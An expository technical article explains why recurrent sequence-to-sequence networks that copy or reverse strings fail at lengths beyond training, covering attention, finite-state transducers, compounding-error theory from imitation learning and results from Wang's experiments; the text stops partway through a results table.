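# Why recurrent sequence-to-sequence models fail on strings longer than those they were trained on

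## The models, the string functions and the test of new lengths

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that reads one string of symbols and writes another. Researchers first built these models for machine translation. A recurrent model reads the input one symbol at a time, keeps a running summary in a vector of fixed size, and then writes the output one symbol at a time. Recurrent models learn many string tasks almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, but they usually fail on longer strings, even when the task is as simple as copying.

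Wang (2023), in *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, trained several recurrent sequence-to-sequence models to copy strings of 6 to 15 random lowercase letters. The best network scored 100.00% on new strings of those lengths, but 37.41% on strings of 1 to 5 and 16 to 30 letters. The test on untrained lengths had the same number of strings at each of its 20 lengths, so the network copied at most half of the longer strings correctly, even if it got every shorter one wrong. Accuracy mostly fell with distance from the trained lengths, and the network usually failed at 30 letters.

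The failure on longer strings seems odd, because the rule for copying is the same for the sixteenth letter as for the fifteenth. The problem must lie in how the network stores and writes a string, or in what it does and does not learn from training. Telling these apart requires knowing in some detail how the models work.

### The recurrent encoder-decoder

A recurrent network applies the same small computation at every position of a string. It first turns the current symbol into a vector eₜ, the symbol's embedding, by looking it up in a table of learned values. It then combines the embedding with its hidden state, the vector it carries forward from step to step:

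hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

The state usually starts as all zeros. The function f is the same at every step, and the state never grows: in Wang's main experiments it holds 512 numbers whether the string has 6 letters or 30. To produce a symbol, the network scores each symbol of the output alphabet against the state and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

p(next symbol is i) = exp(wᵢ · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · hₜ)

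Here wᵢ is a learned weight vector for symbol i. The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to one. Every symbol, even a wrong one, therefore has a probability above zero.

Three versions of f are common. The simple RNN computes hₜ = tanh(W[hₜ₋₁; eₜ] + b). It concatenates the old state and the embedding, multiplies them by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and maps each entry into the range from −1 to 1, so every step rewrites the whole state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state, and three gates, which are sets of learned values between 0 and 1. The gates control how much of the old cell state is kept, how much new material is added, and how much of the result appears in the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates and no separate cell state. Its update is hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙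 h̃ₜ, where h̃ₜ is a proposed new state and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Where zₜ is close to 1, the old value passes through almost unchanged. Both networks use gates because training by gradient descent has trouble connecting an output to an input many steps earlier, and the connection is easier to learn when the value is preserved between them.

An encoder-decoder model uses two recurrent networks. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) proposed the arrangement under that name, and *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) used multilayered LSTMs for both networks to translate English into French. The encoder reads the entire input without producing any output, and its last hidden state becomes the decoder's first. The decoder then receives a special start symbol, updates its state, computes the softmax and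 outputs a symbol, typically the most probable one. That symbol's embedding is the decoder's next input. A model that feeds each output symbol back in this way is autoregressive.

The model keeps writing symbols until it writes the stop symbol, which it must learn to place like any other. The correct output for copying "abc" is therefore four symbols long, including the stop symbol. A model that writes a, b, c and then another letter has failed, even though it copied the whole string correctly.

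Writing one symbol at a time also fixes the form of the probability that the model gives to a whole output. As *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015) sets out, the model breaks the probability of an output y given an input x into one factor per symbol:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The last factor in the product is the probability of the stop symbol. Longer outputs have more factors, and the argument that errors multiply with length starts from this product.

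The encoder passes everything about the input to the decoder in one vector, but the vector's size cannot explain why a model with a 512-number state fails at 30 letters. *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) criticised such networks for needing hidden layers large enough for the longest string they are likely to meet. That criticism is generally correct, but thirty random letters carry only about 141 bits of information, and 512 numbers at ordinary computer precision can hold thousands. Training may or may not find a way to use that capacity.

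### Attention

Wang's perfect copier did not in fact depend on that one vector. It was a GRU model with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder draw on all the encoder's hidden states at every output step. Write h₁, …, h_T for the encoder's states, one per input symbol, and s for the decoder's current state. The decoder first scores how well each encoder state fits its own:

score(s, hᵢ) = vₐ · tanh(Wₐ[s; hᵢ])

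The vector vₐ and the matrix Wₐ are learned. (Other scoring formulas exist; this is the one in Wang's models.) A softmax over input positions turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the weighted sum of the encoder states is the context vector c:

aᵢ = exp(score(s, hᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(score(s, hⱼ))

c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_Th_T

Suppose a model copying "abc" has written a and should now write b, and its three scores are 1, 4 and 1. The exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which give weights of roughly 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05. The context vector is therefore mostly h₂, the encoder's state just after it read b. The decoder joins this vector to the embedding of a, the symbol it wrote last, and feeds both into its recurrent update. The softmax over letters then puts most of its probability on b. The decoder writes b and repeats the calculation at the next step, where the largest weight should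 be on h₃.

These equations contain no position numbers, so whatever moves the weight from the second letter to the third has to be in the vectors themselves. Training has shaped those vectors only at the lengths in the training data.

### Four string functions

A string function, or transduction, assigns one output string to each input string. Wang used four. In the table, w stands for the input and n for its length.

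| Function | Rule | Output for "abc" | Output length | Finite-state machine it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | w | abc | n | one-way |
| Reversal | w backwards | cba | n | two-way |
| Total reduplication | ww | abcabc | 2n | two-way |
| Quadratic copying | w written n times | abcabcabc | n² | two-way, with counting |

The last column comes from the theory of finite-state transducers, machines with a fixed number of internal states that move along an input and write as they go. Identity needs one state and one pass from left to right, with the machine writing each letter as it reads it. A one-way machine cannot compute reversal. The first output letter is the last input letter, so the machine would have to hold the entire string in its states, and it has too few states for a long enough string. A two-way machine can move to the right-hand end and write on the way back. Dartois and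 Gastin (2025), in *Reversible Pebble Transducers*, give reversal as their example of a function that a two-way machine can compute and a one-way machine cannot.

A two-way transducer performs total reduplication by copying the input in one pass, returning to the start without writing, and copying it again. Linguists care about reduplication because many languages double all or part of a word for grammatical purposes. Dolatian and Heinz (2020), in *Computing and classifying reduplication with 2-way finite-state transducers*, describe two-way transducers for such patterns and find that they need few states. *Regular and polyregular theories of reduplication* (2023) likewise places the process in the class of regular functions, which are those that deterministic two-way transducers compute.

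Quadratic copying falls outside that class because its output has length n², which eventually exceeds any linear bound. Suppose a deterministic two-way machine has k states and reads an input of n letters with a marker at each end. There are at most k(n + 2) combinations of state and position. If the machine repeated one, it would loop forever, so it must halt within k(n + 2) steps. Each step writes at most a fixed number of symbols, so the output grows at most linearly with n. Nguyễn and Noûs (2021) state the same bound for regular functions in *Comparison-free Polyregular Functions*.

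The machine cannot keep track of how many copies it has made unless it has a movable marker, called a pebble. It places the pebble on the first letter, copies the whole string, moves the pebble one letter to the right and copies the string again, stopping after the copy it makes with the pebble on the last letter. Dartois and Gastin give a six-state machine with one pebble for the closely related squaring function, which also marks the i-th letter in the i-th copy. Erasing the marks gives quadratic copying. *Polyregular functions* (Bojańczyk, 2018) proposes the functions of pebble machines as a fourth standard class, after those of the deterministic one-way, the unambiguous one-way and the two-way machines. The output of a pebble machine can grow as a power of the input length.

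This ranking may not match the order of difficulty for neural networks. A transducer writes while it reads, but an encoder-decoder model reads the whole string before writing anything, so even for identity it has to store the whole string. In copying, the gap between reading a letter and writing it is n steps for every letter of an n-letter string. In reversal, the gap is one step for the last letter, three for the one before it, and so on up to 2n − 1 for the first. The average is n in both cases, but reversal has some very short gaps from which learning can start. Wang therefore expected reversal to be easier than copying for models without attention. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* had already reported a similar effect in translation, where feeding in the source sentences backwards markedly improved the results. The paper attributed this to the many short-range links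 that the reversal created between source and target.

### Training, and lengths the model has not met

The model is trained on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to raise the probability it gives to each correct symbol. At each step, the decoder receives a previous symbol, which is the correct one under teacher forcing, whatever the model predicted, and the model's own last output in free running. *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs* (2019) describes the usual combination of teacher forcing in training and free running at test time.

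Suppose the target is "abc" and the model predicts x where b belongs. Under teacher forcing, the mistake adds to the loss at that step, but the next input is still b, so the model predicts c from a correct beginning. In free running, the next input is x. A decoder trained only with teacher forcing has never had to continue after its own mistake. Wang trained with teacher forcing, mainly because it speeds up learning.

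In-distribution lengths are input lengths that occurred in training, and out-of-distribution lengths are those that did not. For Wang's models, the in-distribution lengths are 6 to 15 and the out-of-distribution lengths are 1 to 5 and 16 to 30. The strings are new in the tests at both kinds of length, apart from unavoidable repeats among strings of one or two letters. There are about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible strings of 15 letters and the training set held 1,000 of them, so a model that copies new 15-letter strings must have learned something general about strings of that length rather than recalling them. The out-of-distribution test checks whether the model learned the function itself or only a mapping that agrees with the function at lengths 6 to 15. Nothing in training specifically favors the function itself, and even the choice of which version of each network to keep depended on accuracy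 at the trained lengths.

Exact string functions suit this test because the right answer is known at every length. A long sentence has many acceptable translations, and long sentences also differ from short ones in grammar and subject matter, so a drop in translation quality can have several causes. Random strings of 15 and 30 letters differ only in length. The experimenter can generate as many as the test requires, and a program can mark every output. One clear failure shows that the model did not learn the function, but a model that succeeds at every length up to 30 may still fail at 31.

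Researchers still use the method, including on newer networks. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) includes a task with no rule to apply. The input is a string of symbols, the examples give a colour for each symbol, and the correct output is the list of colours. On strings of length eight that repeated a single symbol, a Transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence, scored 98.8%. At lengths nine and ten, which were beyond the training range, no LSTM or Transformer in the comparison scored above 0.1%.

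### Three ways to score an output

Wang used three measures, which can make the same failure look more or less severe. All three count the stop symbol as part of the output. Full-sequence accuracy is the share of test strings whose whole output is correct. First n-symbol accuracy is the length of the correct stretch at the start of the output, as a proportion of the target's length. Overlap rate is the proportion of positions where the output matches the target, including positions after an error.

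If the target is "abcdef", which has seven symbols with the stop, and the model writes "abcxef" and then stops, its full-sequence score is 0. Only the first three symbols are correct before the error, so first n-symbol accuracy is 43%. Six of the seven positions match, so overlap is 86%. If the model instead leaves out the d and writes "abcef", that is also a single error, but every later symbol moves one place to the left and no longer matches. Overlap falls to three positions of seven, the same as the first n-symbol score. So a high overlap with a low full-sequence score points to isolated substitutions, whereas a model that skips or repeats a letter does badly on both. Even a model that guesses letters at random has an overlap of about 4%, since there are 26 letters.

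Grefenstette and colleagues had earlier used the first two measures, calling them coarse and fine accuracy. Coarse accuracy is the fraction of test strings for which the whole output is correct. Fine accuracy is the fraction of the target's symbols produced correctly before the first error, averaged over the test strings. Their best plain LSTM for copying, trained on strings of 8 to 64 symbols, scored 0.98 on both measures at those lengths. On strings of 65 to 128 symbols, its coarse accuracy was 0.01 and its fine accuracy 0.50, meaning that it copied almost no strings completely but on average got halfway through before its first error.

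## The theory of how errors accumulate with output length

A longer output gives the model more chances to write a wrong symbol, and one wrong symbol makes the whole output count as wrong. According to a common explanation of the failure on long strings, the network errs at some small rate per symbol, so the chances of success multiply and accuracy falls exponentially with length. The algebra is correct, but whether it explains the failures that Wang observed depends on how the error rate itself changes as the strings get longer, which the algebra doesn't determine.

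### From the chain rule to exponential decay

Let L be the number of symbols in the correct output. Write εₜ for the chance that symbol t is wrong when every earlier symbol was right. This is the per-symbol error rate at position t. A fully correct output needs a right first symbol, then a right second symbol after a right first one, and so on to the end. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all of this happens:

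P(correct) = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε_L)

The product holds for any model whatsoever. If the error rate has the same value ε at every position, it simplifies to

P(correct) = (1 − ε)^L

At ε = 1%, the model gets 86% of 15-symbol outputs entirely right, 74% of 30-symbol outputs and 37% of 100-symbol outputs. (Counting the stop symbol as one more position lowers each figure by less than a percentage point.)

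The exponent is the length of the output, so functions with longer outputs have lower success rates at the same input length. With ε = 0.1% and an input of 15 letters, copying succeeds 98.5% of the time, total reduplication (30 output symbols) 97.0%, and quadratic copying (225 output symbols) about 80%. If the input grows to 30 letters, copying still succeeds 97.0% of the time, but quadratic copying now has 900 output symbols and succeeds only 41% of the time. A network could therefore be equally reliable per symbol on all three functions and still score far lower on quadratic copying.

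Under this formula, accuracy halves with every ln 2/ε additional symbols, which is about 69 symbols at ε = 1% and 693 at ε = 0.1%. To get 95% of outputs right at length L, the model needs a per-symbol error rate of at most 1 − 0.95^(1/L), or roughly 0.051/L. That is 0.34% for 15 symbols, 0.17% for 30 and 0.023% for 225.

### What has to stay constant

The formula holds even when a network's errors depend on one another, although people often object to it on those grounds. This is because εₜ is the probability of an error at position t given that all earlier symbols were correct. Suppose two copying networks each have a 1% chance of error at every position until their first mistake. One then copies the rest of the string perfectly, while the other writes only nonsense, so its errors are strongly dependent. Both get 74% of 30-symbol outputs entirely right, because what a network does after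 its first mistake doesn't affect εₜ.

The formula requires a constant error rate, but the rate can easily change over the course of the output. Suppose the network never errs on half of the test strings and errs at 2% per symbol on the other half. The overall rate at the first symbol is 1%. By the hundredth symbol, most of the hard strings have already gone wrong, so the outputs that are still correct belong mostly to easy strings, and their error rate has dropped to 0.24%. The network gets 57% of 100-symbol outputs right, whereas a constant 1% rate would give 37%.

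The error rate may also fall because later symbols are easier to predict. If εₜ is 1% divided by t², accuracy never drops below about 98.4%, because the rates add up to only about 1.6%. Accuracy goes to zero with length only if the sum of the rates grows without limit. It decays exponentially if the rate never falls below a fixed positive value ε, since P(correct) is then at most (1 − ε)^L.

On strings longer than those in training, the error rate per symbol, ε, may rise, because it can depend on the length of the input as well as the position in the output. A copying network with an error rate of 0.1% on 15-letter strings and 5% on 30-letter strings would copy 98.5% of the shorter strings correctly, but only 21% of the longer ones. Had the rate stayed at 0.1%, accuracy at 30 letters would have been 97.0%, so the extra letters alone account for about 1.5 points of the drop and the higher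 rate accounts for the rest. The chain rule does not determine how the rate at 30 letters relates to the rate at 15. Predicting accuracy on long strings by raising (1 − ε) to a higher power therefore assumes that ε stays the same as strings get longer, which is what a test of length generalisation is meant to find out.

### Feeding mistakes back into the decoder

In free running, a decoder has to continue from its own mistakes, but this does not affect full-sequence accuracy and so cannot explain why that accuracy is low on long outputs.

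With greedy decoding, a trained network always writes the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability. If it processes the same input once with teacher forcing and once in free running, its first mistake, if it makes one, comes at the same position in both runs. Until then, its own previous symbols are the correct ones, so the decoder receives the same inputs in both runs, reaches the same hidden state and writes the same next symbol. The two outputs are therefore either both fully correct or both wrong, whatever the decoder writes after the first mistake.

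Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a version of this that also covers models that choose symbols at random. They show that when an expert is deterministic, the probability that a learner disagrees with it at least once in a run is the same whether the expert's or the learner's choices determine what comes next. If the correct string is treated as the expert, the first kind of run is teacher forcing and the second is free running.

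Feedback does affect partial credit. Suppose the network copies a 30-letter string and gets the tenth letter wrong. Under teacher forcing, it may get everything else right, including the stop symbol, so that 30 of 31 symbols match and the overlap rate is 97%. In free running, the same mistake may leave the decoder matching the rest of the target only at chance level, which would give an overlap rate of about 32%. In both cases, full-sequence accuracy is zero and first n-symbol accuracy is 29%.

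The equivalence holds for one trained network run in two ways, so it does not show whether a different training method would help. A decoder trained on its own mistakes has different weights, and its error rate after a correct beginning may be lower or higher.

### An error rate of zero

Since (1 − ε)^L goes to zero for any positive ε, the formula implies that long outputs must eventually fail if a model has a positive ε at every length. A model that samples each symbol from the softmax probabilities has a positive ε at every step, because the softmax gives every wrong symbol some probability. There is also evidence that trained networks give wrong strings too much probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained LSTMs and Transformers on text generated by another language model, so they knew the true probability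 of every sequence. The trained networks underestimated the probability of sequences from that source and tended to overestimate that of corrupted ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

Greedy decoding only requires the correct symbol to be the most probable one at each step. If that symbol has a probability of 0.6 at each of 30 steps, the model assigns the whole string a probability of 0.6³⁰, or about two in ten million, but the greedy decoder still writes it correctly every time. A greedy decoder always gives the same output for the same input, so its ε is the proportion of strings, among those it has handled correctly so far, on which it gets the next symbol wrong. This proportion can be zero, and for Wang's best copier it was zero or very close to it on the trained lengths. A hand-written program that copies a string also writes one symbol at a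 time, and its ε is zero at every length.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning have worked out what happens when a system's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from an expert's examples, such as steering a car from recordings of a driver. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met. Teacher forcing trains a decoder in the same way. Here the expert is the correct string function, a situation is an input plus the output so far, an action is the next symbol, and the horizon, or number of steps, is the output length.

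Concern about compounding errors goes back at least to *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which proved that the cost of imitation mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. When the learner acts on its own for T steps, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

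In a string of L symbols, the chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the chances at each position, which is Lε. An output with a mistake has at most L wrong symbols, so the expected number of wrong symbols is at most L × Lε, which is why the bound grows with the square of the length. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculate this number more exactly for a learner that gets every symbol wrong after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the learner gets that symbol and every later one wrong, L − t + 1 in all. Multiplying each of these counts by its probability and adding the results gives the expected number of wrong symbols.

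The calculation uses the same exponential as before and shows how three descriptions of compounding are compatible: that failure grows in proportion to length, that accuracy decays exponentially, and that errors grow quadratically. The table gives all three for a constant ε of 1%.

| Output length L | Fully correct outputs | Failed outputs | Lε | Expected wrong symbols with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
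| 5 | 95.1% | 4.9% | 5% | 0.15 |
| 15 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 15% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 74.0% | 26.0% | 30% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% | 100% | 37 |

The share of failed outputs is 1 − (1 − ε)^L. While Lε is small, this is nearly equal to Lε, so the exponential curve starts out looking like a straight line. At 100 symbols, the curve is still below the line, which has reached 100%. The quadratic growth is in the expected number of wrong symbols. Doubling the length from 15 to 30 nearly doubles both the share of failures and the number of symbols that each failure spoils, so the expected number of wrong symbols rises almost fourfold.

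A decoder that recovers from errors does better by this measure. In an example that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen (2006), the expected number of mistakes over T steps is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. The same formula applies to a sequence of zeros and ones in which each slip flips every symbol from then on, until another slip flips them back. At ε = 1%, it gives 3.9 expected mistakes over 30 steps, against 0.3 if the learner always received the correct previous symbol. More generally, if one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over right afterwards, and the learner has error rate ε in the situations it reaches by its own actions, then its extra loss is at most uTε. This bound grows only linearly with T when u is small. Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to achieve a low error rate in those situations by asking the expert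 what to do in them.

None of this rescues full-sequence accuracy. Exact match charges the full price for a single wrong symbol, so recovery afterwards earns nothing.

### When more length does not mean more failure

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, but in practice ε results from training and may depend on the horizon. Foster and colleagues showed that this dependence can change the result completely.

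They studied behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for sequence models, which penalises the model by the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the correct symbol. By the chain rule, adding up these penalties over an output gives the logarithm of one over the probability of the whole output. A model that minimises the sum is therefore a maximum-likelihood estimate of the distribution of whole outputs, and Foster and colleagues analyse it as one, without passing through a per-symbol error rate. Let Π be the set of models that training can choose from, |Π| its size, N the number of training examples and R the largest possible total reward. For a deterministic expert, the learner's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

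8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / N

If the reward is 1 for a fully correct string and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and the shortfall is the failure rate. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training strings and δ = 1%, the bound on that rate is about 1.5%. This figure is only an illustration, because a real network has vastly more than a million possible settings, but output length does not appear in the bound.

A network can get 98% of outputs right at whatever length it trains on and still fit (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the error rate per symbol and L is the output length. It needs an ε of about 0.13% at 15 symbols and 0.067% at 30. Under the conditions of the theorem, training on longer outputs lowers ε enough to offset the extra factors.

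The conditions are demanding. Π must contain a model that computes the correct function (realizability), and training must find the model with the lowest loss. The total reward must stay bounded as the horizon grows. The steps must share parameters so that Π does not grow with the horizon, which a recurrent network satisfies by applying the same function f at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues had shown that error growing with the square of the horizon is unavoidable in general, even for a learner that can consult the expert during training. Foster and colleagues attribute this quadratic growth to learners having to learn a separate rule for each time step.

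Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking task and on the Atari game Beamrider, and found that longer horizons did not significantly increase the imitators' shortfall relative to the expert. The shortfall did grow with the horizon on their task closest to a string function, in which a model received a sequence of brackets and had to close all the open ones in the correct order. They attribute this to the expert's task becoming harder, since longer bracket strings need a more complex network. Consistent with this, a measure of complexity based on the size of the expert's weights rose with the horizon.

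All these results, including the quadratic bound, assume the same horizon in training and testing, and this is the condition that matters most for longer strings. In the experiments, Foster and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with new training data for each horizon, and never tested an imitator at a longer horizon than it was trained on. The theorems do not cover that case, and an example shows why they could not. Suppose Π contains just two rules. One copies strings of every length, and the other copies strings of up to 15 letters but drops every letter after the fifteenth. Both rules have zero loss on training strings of 6 to 15 letters, so the learner cannot distinguish them however many such strings it sees, even though Π is small and contains the correct function. The bound correctly guarantees near-perfect copying at 6 to 15 letters, but at 30 letters the learner may have an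 error rate of 0 or fail every time, depending on which rule it chose.

### Models that cannot represent the function

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case without realizability, where no model in Π matches the target exactly. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between a model's distribution over whole outputs and the true one. This distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. They ask how many times larger it can be for the trained model than for the best model in Π, even with unlimited data.

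For next-symbol prediction with the logarithmic loss, this factor grows at least in proportion to the output length H, even when all the models in Π are well behaved, and in the worst case it is infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues reduced the factor to roughly H by modifying the loss, and proved that no loss that adds up penalties symbol by symbol can do fundamentally better. A different statistical method keeps the factor constant at every length, so the training data contain enough information to avoid the growth. However, that method requires an impractical optimisation. Rohatgi and colleagues also showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can improve on the growth by much for a simple class of autoregressive models.

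The growth here is linear in H until the model is as wrong as it can be, and the result again concerns outputs of the length used in training. Its relevance to copying depends on whether a recurrent network can represent the copying function. Without attention, a network with a state of fixed size and finite precision cannot copy strings of every length, because there are more long strings than states, and in that sense it is misspecified for copying in general. It need not be misspecified for strings of 30 letters, because the state has ample room to store one.

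### Discrete symbols and continuous actions

The literature also uses "exponential" for a much more severe effect, growth in the size of the error itself. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study learners whose actions are real numbers, such as the forces in a robot's joints. They construct problems in which the learner's error when it acts alone exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, if a robot is off course by 0.01 and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2, it is off by about 2.4 after 30 steps.

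Their main result applies when the expert and the learner both act deterministically and smoothly, so that small changes in the situation cause small changes in the action, and the learner does not know how its actions affect the environment. It holds even if the environment is stable, so that small disturbances die out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can avoid the effect in stable environments by committing to several actions at a time, and in less stable ones by training on demonstrations in which the expert's actions include random noise.

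According to Simchowitz and colleagues, errors compound at most polynomially in the horizon when the symbols are discrete. This is because a learner can match a discrete action exactly, whereas it almost never gets a real-valued action exactly right. If a decoder writes b where b belongs, the output contains no small deviation for later steps to magnify.

A recurrent decoder is a mixed case because it writes discrete symbols from a continuous hidden state. The state may drift away from where it should be while every symbol is still correct. These theorems do not establish whether this happens in trained copying networks, but if it does, the drift appears in the formula as a rate εₜ that rises with t.

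### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularized the multiplication argument in 2023 by applying it to large language models. Let e be the chance that any new token (a word or piece of a word) takes the answer outside the tree of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun argued that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem. The forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* includes a corollary, which also follows from the half-length ln 2/e, that halving the error rate, an outstanding achievement, only doubles the length of text the model can write coherently.

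Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. His definition of e makes that assumption unnecessary. An answer that has left the tree of correct answers has failed by definition, regardless of how its later errors depend on one another. The argument needs only that e stays above some fixed value while the answer is still in the tree.

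A better objection is that few mistakes in ordinary text are final. A language model can write something false and correct it two sentences later, and there are usually many acceptable ways to continue. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are unrecoverable in systems that use a verifier, a component that checks the output as it develops. An exact string function such as copying, however, has only one correct output for each input, and the decoder cannot take back a letter. The objection therefore does not apply to these functions, and LeCun's argument fits them better than the language models he had in mind.

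Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the constant rate instead. They divide tokens into two kinds. Key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the model gets them wrong at a relatively high rate e_key. The other tokens follow from grammar and nearby words, and their rate e_non is low and falls as context builds up. With k key tokens among n, the model becomes

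P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If k grows like the logarithm of n, and errors on the other tokens become negligible, accuracy falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, accuracy falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, because a long text contains only a limited number of important decisions, accuracy levels off. With e_key at 5% and k equal to the square root of n, accuracy is 60% at 100 tokens and 36% at 400.

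Dividing tokens into two kinds slows the decay only if k grows more slowly than n. If 10% of tokens are key tokens at every length, then k is 40 at 400 tokens, and the first factor alone brings accuracy down to 13%. The model is then an ordinary exponential with an averaged error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues offer slower growth as a hypothesis, but the evidence they cite for key tokens is an estimated share of about 9% in natural text, and a fixed share would make k grow in proportion to n. They also say that their framework combines other people's findings and that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the predicted curves are not fits to data.

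For random strings, the two-rate model still predicts that the chance of a fully correct copy falls exponentially with length. Knowing the first nine letters of such a string does not help in guessing the tenth, so a copying network has to recover every letter from the input. Every letter is therefore a key token, k equals n, and the formula reduces to (1 − e_key)^n.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, keeps the exponential and asks what makes it steeper for some tasks than for others. An output counts as acceptable if its distance from the reference stays within a tolerance. Majumdar treats the chance of this as a survival probability: at each step the output may take a fatal error, and smaller errors use up some of the tolerance and leave less for later. If the chance of a fatal error is at least ε at every step, the chance of an acceptable output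 of length L is at most

γ(L) × e^(−εL)

The factor γ(L) is 1 if no smaller errors accumulate, and it shrinks as they do. Majumdar argues that the rate depends on how strongly the output positions depend on one another once the input and all the other positions are known. In program code, most such dependencies are between nearby positions, so an error does limited damage, whereas an early error in a poem can spoil the whole poem because almost every position depends on every other.

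The formal results support this contrast less strongly than the examples suggest. Majumdar assumes that the extra damage at each step is proportional to the strength of the dependence on earlier errors. Under this assumption, γ(L) falls at least exponentially fast when dependence is widespread and at most exponentially fast when it is local. But a remark by Majumdar implies that γ(L) can never fall faster than exponentially, whatever the pattern of dependence. It could therefore fall exponentially for both kinds of task, with any difference between them lying in constants that the theory does not determine.

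For the four string functions, the input determines the whole output, so once the input is known, no output position carries any further information about another. All the dependencies in Majumdar's sense are therefore zero, even in total reduplication, where the second half of the output repeats the first. Under exact match, any wrong symbol makes the whole output wrong, so there are no smaller errors either. The factor γ(L) is then 1, and the bound reduces to e^(−εL), a slightly looser form of the constant-rate formula. This bound still requires an error rate of at least ε at every step. In an ambiguous task, the ambiguity itself can provide such a minimum, since even a perfect model cannot predict which of several answers the reference contains. Copying has no ambiguity, so a positive ε can come only from the trained network, and one has to measure it at each length.

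## Controlled experiments on copying, reversing and repeating strings

Wang trained simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, with and without attention, on all four string functions. Every network received the same input strings and training procedure, so any difference in accuracy comes from the function, the type of network or chance variation between runs.

### How Wang trained and tested the networks

The inputs were random strings of lowercase letters. The training set had 1,000 strings of each length from 6 to 15, and Wang used a development set of the same size to monitor training. One test set had 5,000 new strings of each trained length. The other had 5,000 strings of each untrained length (1 to 5 and 16 to 30), or 100,000 in total.

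Each encoder and decoder had a single layer with a hidden state of 512 numbers, and the encoder read the string only from left to right. Wang made the networks large so that they could fit the training strings. Training used teacher forcing and lasted for up to 500 epochs, or passes through the training set. The weights were adjusted ten times per epoch, once for each training length, for a maximum of 5,000 adjustments. Training ended early when the network got every development string right, or when its accuracy exceeded 99.99% on the training set and 99.50% on the development set.

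Wang tested each network on the development set every ten epochs and kept the version with the highest score. Wang trained each network three times and reported the run with the highest weighted average of accuracy at trained lengths (40%) and untrained lengths (60%). The reported figures are therefore somewhat better than those of a typical run. For example, the GRU with attention copied 37.41% of strings at untrained lengths in its best run and 33.75% on average.

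### Accuracy at trained and untrained lengths

Each table cell lists full-sequence accuracy, in percent, on the training strings, new strings of the trained lengths, and strings of untrained lengths, in that order.

| Function | Attention | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | yes | 100.00 / 99.97 / 25.52 | 100.00 / 100.00 / 37.41 | 100.00 / 100.00 / 36.37 |
| Identity | no | 69.74 / 42.82 / 0.00 | 98.26 / 70.46 / 10.41 | 100.00 / 77.57 / 10.01 |
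| Reversal | yes | 100.00 / 99.98 / 40.14 | 100.00 / 99.87 / 23.54 | 100.00 / 99.88 / 25.79 |
| Reversal | no | 100.00 / 99.55 / 23.89 | 100.00 / 88.46 / 19.72 | 100.00 / 92.85 / 12.42 |
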